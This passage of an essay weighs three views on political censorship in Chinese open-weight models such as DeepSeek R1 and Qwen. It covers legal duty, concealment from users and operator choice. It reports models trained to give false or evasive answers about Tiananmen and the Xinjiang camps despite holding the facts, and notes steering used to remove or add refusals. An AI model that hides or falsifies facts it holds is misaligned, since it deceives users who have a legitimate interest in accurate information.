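Chinese companies train their models under a legal duty, which is the strongest reason to see a difference in kind. An American company is free to correct a model whose answers in Chinese flatter Beijing, but a Chinese company that corrected its model too thoroughly could fail the official assessment and lose the right to offer it to the public at home. It could still train a less censored version for export, though the rules don't encourage this.

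### Hiding facts from the person who asks

A second view puts less weight on who gives the orders. On this view, the censorship is wrong because a model holds the facts someone asks for but gives a false or evasive answer. The user has a direct interest in knowing what happened at Tiananmen and harms nobody by finding out. People outside China, and many inside it, never had any say in the rule that keeps this information from them. Arnaud Froger of Reporters Without Borders calls the current Chinese models "a state‑of‑the‑art instrument for tight control over information".

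Safety limits look different by this standard, even though they also withhold information. They protect other people from what the user might do, and a model can refuse to explain how to grow a pathogen without claiming that the pathogen is harmless. Developers can also be open about these limits. Moonshot announced what it had removed from K3.1 Pro and published scores with and without it, but DeepSeek's notes on R1 don't list the subjects its training affects.

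It is hard to decide what counts as hiding. Denying that the Xinjiang camps existed clearly does, but Qwen's upbeat answer about China's international reputation is less clear. An American model may also leave out awkward facts because its training text rarely mentioned them. It would be unfair to call all of this concealment. The charge is strongest when a model demonstrably has the facts, comparable models state them, and the developer trained it to answer otherwise. Much of R1's behaviour meets those conditions, although outsiders can't see the training itself.

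Even if DeepSeek published a list of forbidden subjects, that would not fully answer the charge. Foreign users could look elsewhere, but users in China would still have few alternatives.

### Letting whoever runs the model decide

Open weights suggest a third answer, that the developer's values should stop mattering once someone else runs the model. Whoever runs it pays for the hardware, knows the users and is responsible for the results under local law. A German newspaper can remove the censorship, and a school can add limits for children, without the developer's permission. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* lists "the ability to own and control implementation decisions" among the reasons people choose open models. Lim and Wen describe a similar appeal for governments that want to depend less on foreign suppliers.

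This way of handling political differences has considerable advantages. It doesn't require Beijing, Washington and Brussels to agree on a neutral account of Taiwan, and it explains why censorship in an open model is less troubling than the same censorship in a closed one.

Letting operators decide which of a developer's restrictions to keep can't be a general rule. If it applied to help with weapons, each operator could decide whether to expose everyone else to the risk. The operator and the user are also often different people. Since steering can add refusals as well as remove them, a government or employer could use it to censor a model more heavily than DeepSeek did. In China, companies that offer a service to the public have little choice anyway, because the rules on political content apply whatever model they use.

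An operator can only make decisions about what it knows is in the model. A Japanese firm that buys a "domestic" model built on Qwen hasn't chosen Alibaba's account of Taiwan, and neither have its customers. For the choice to be real, companies would have to tell buyers which model they started from and what they changed. The licences don't require them to name the original model.
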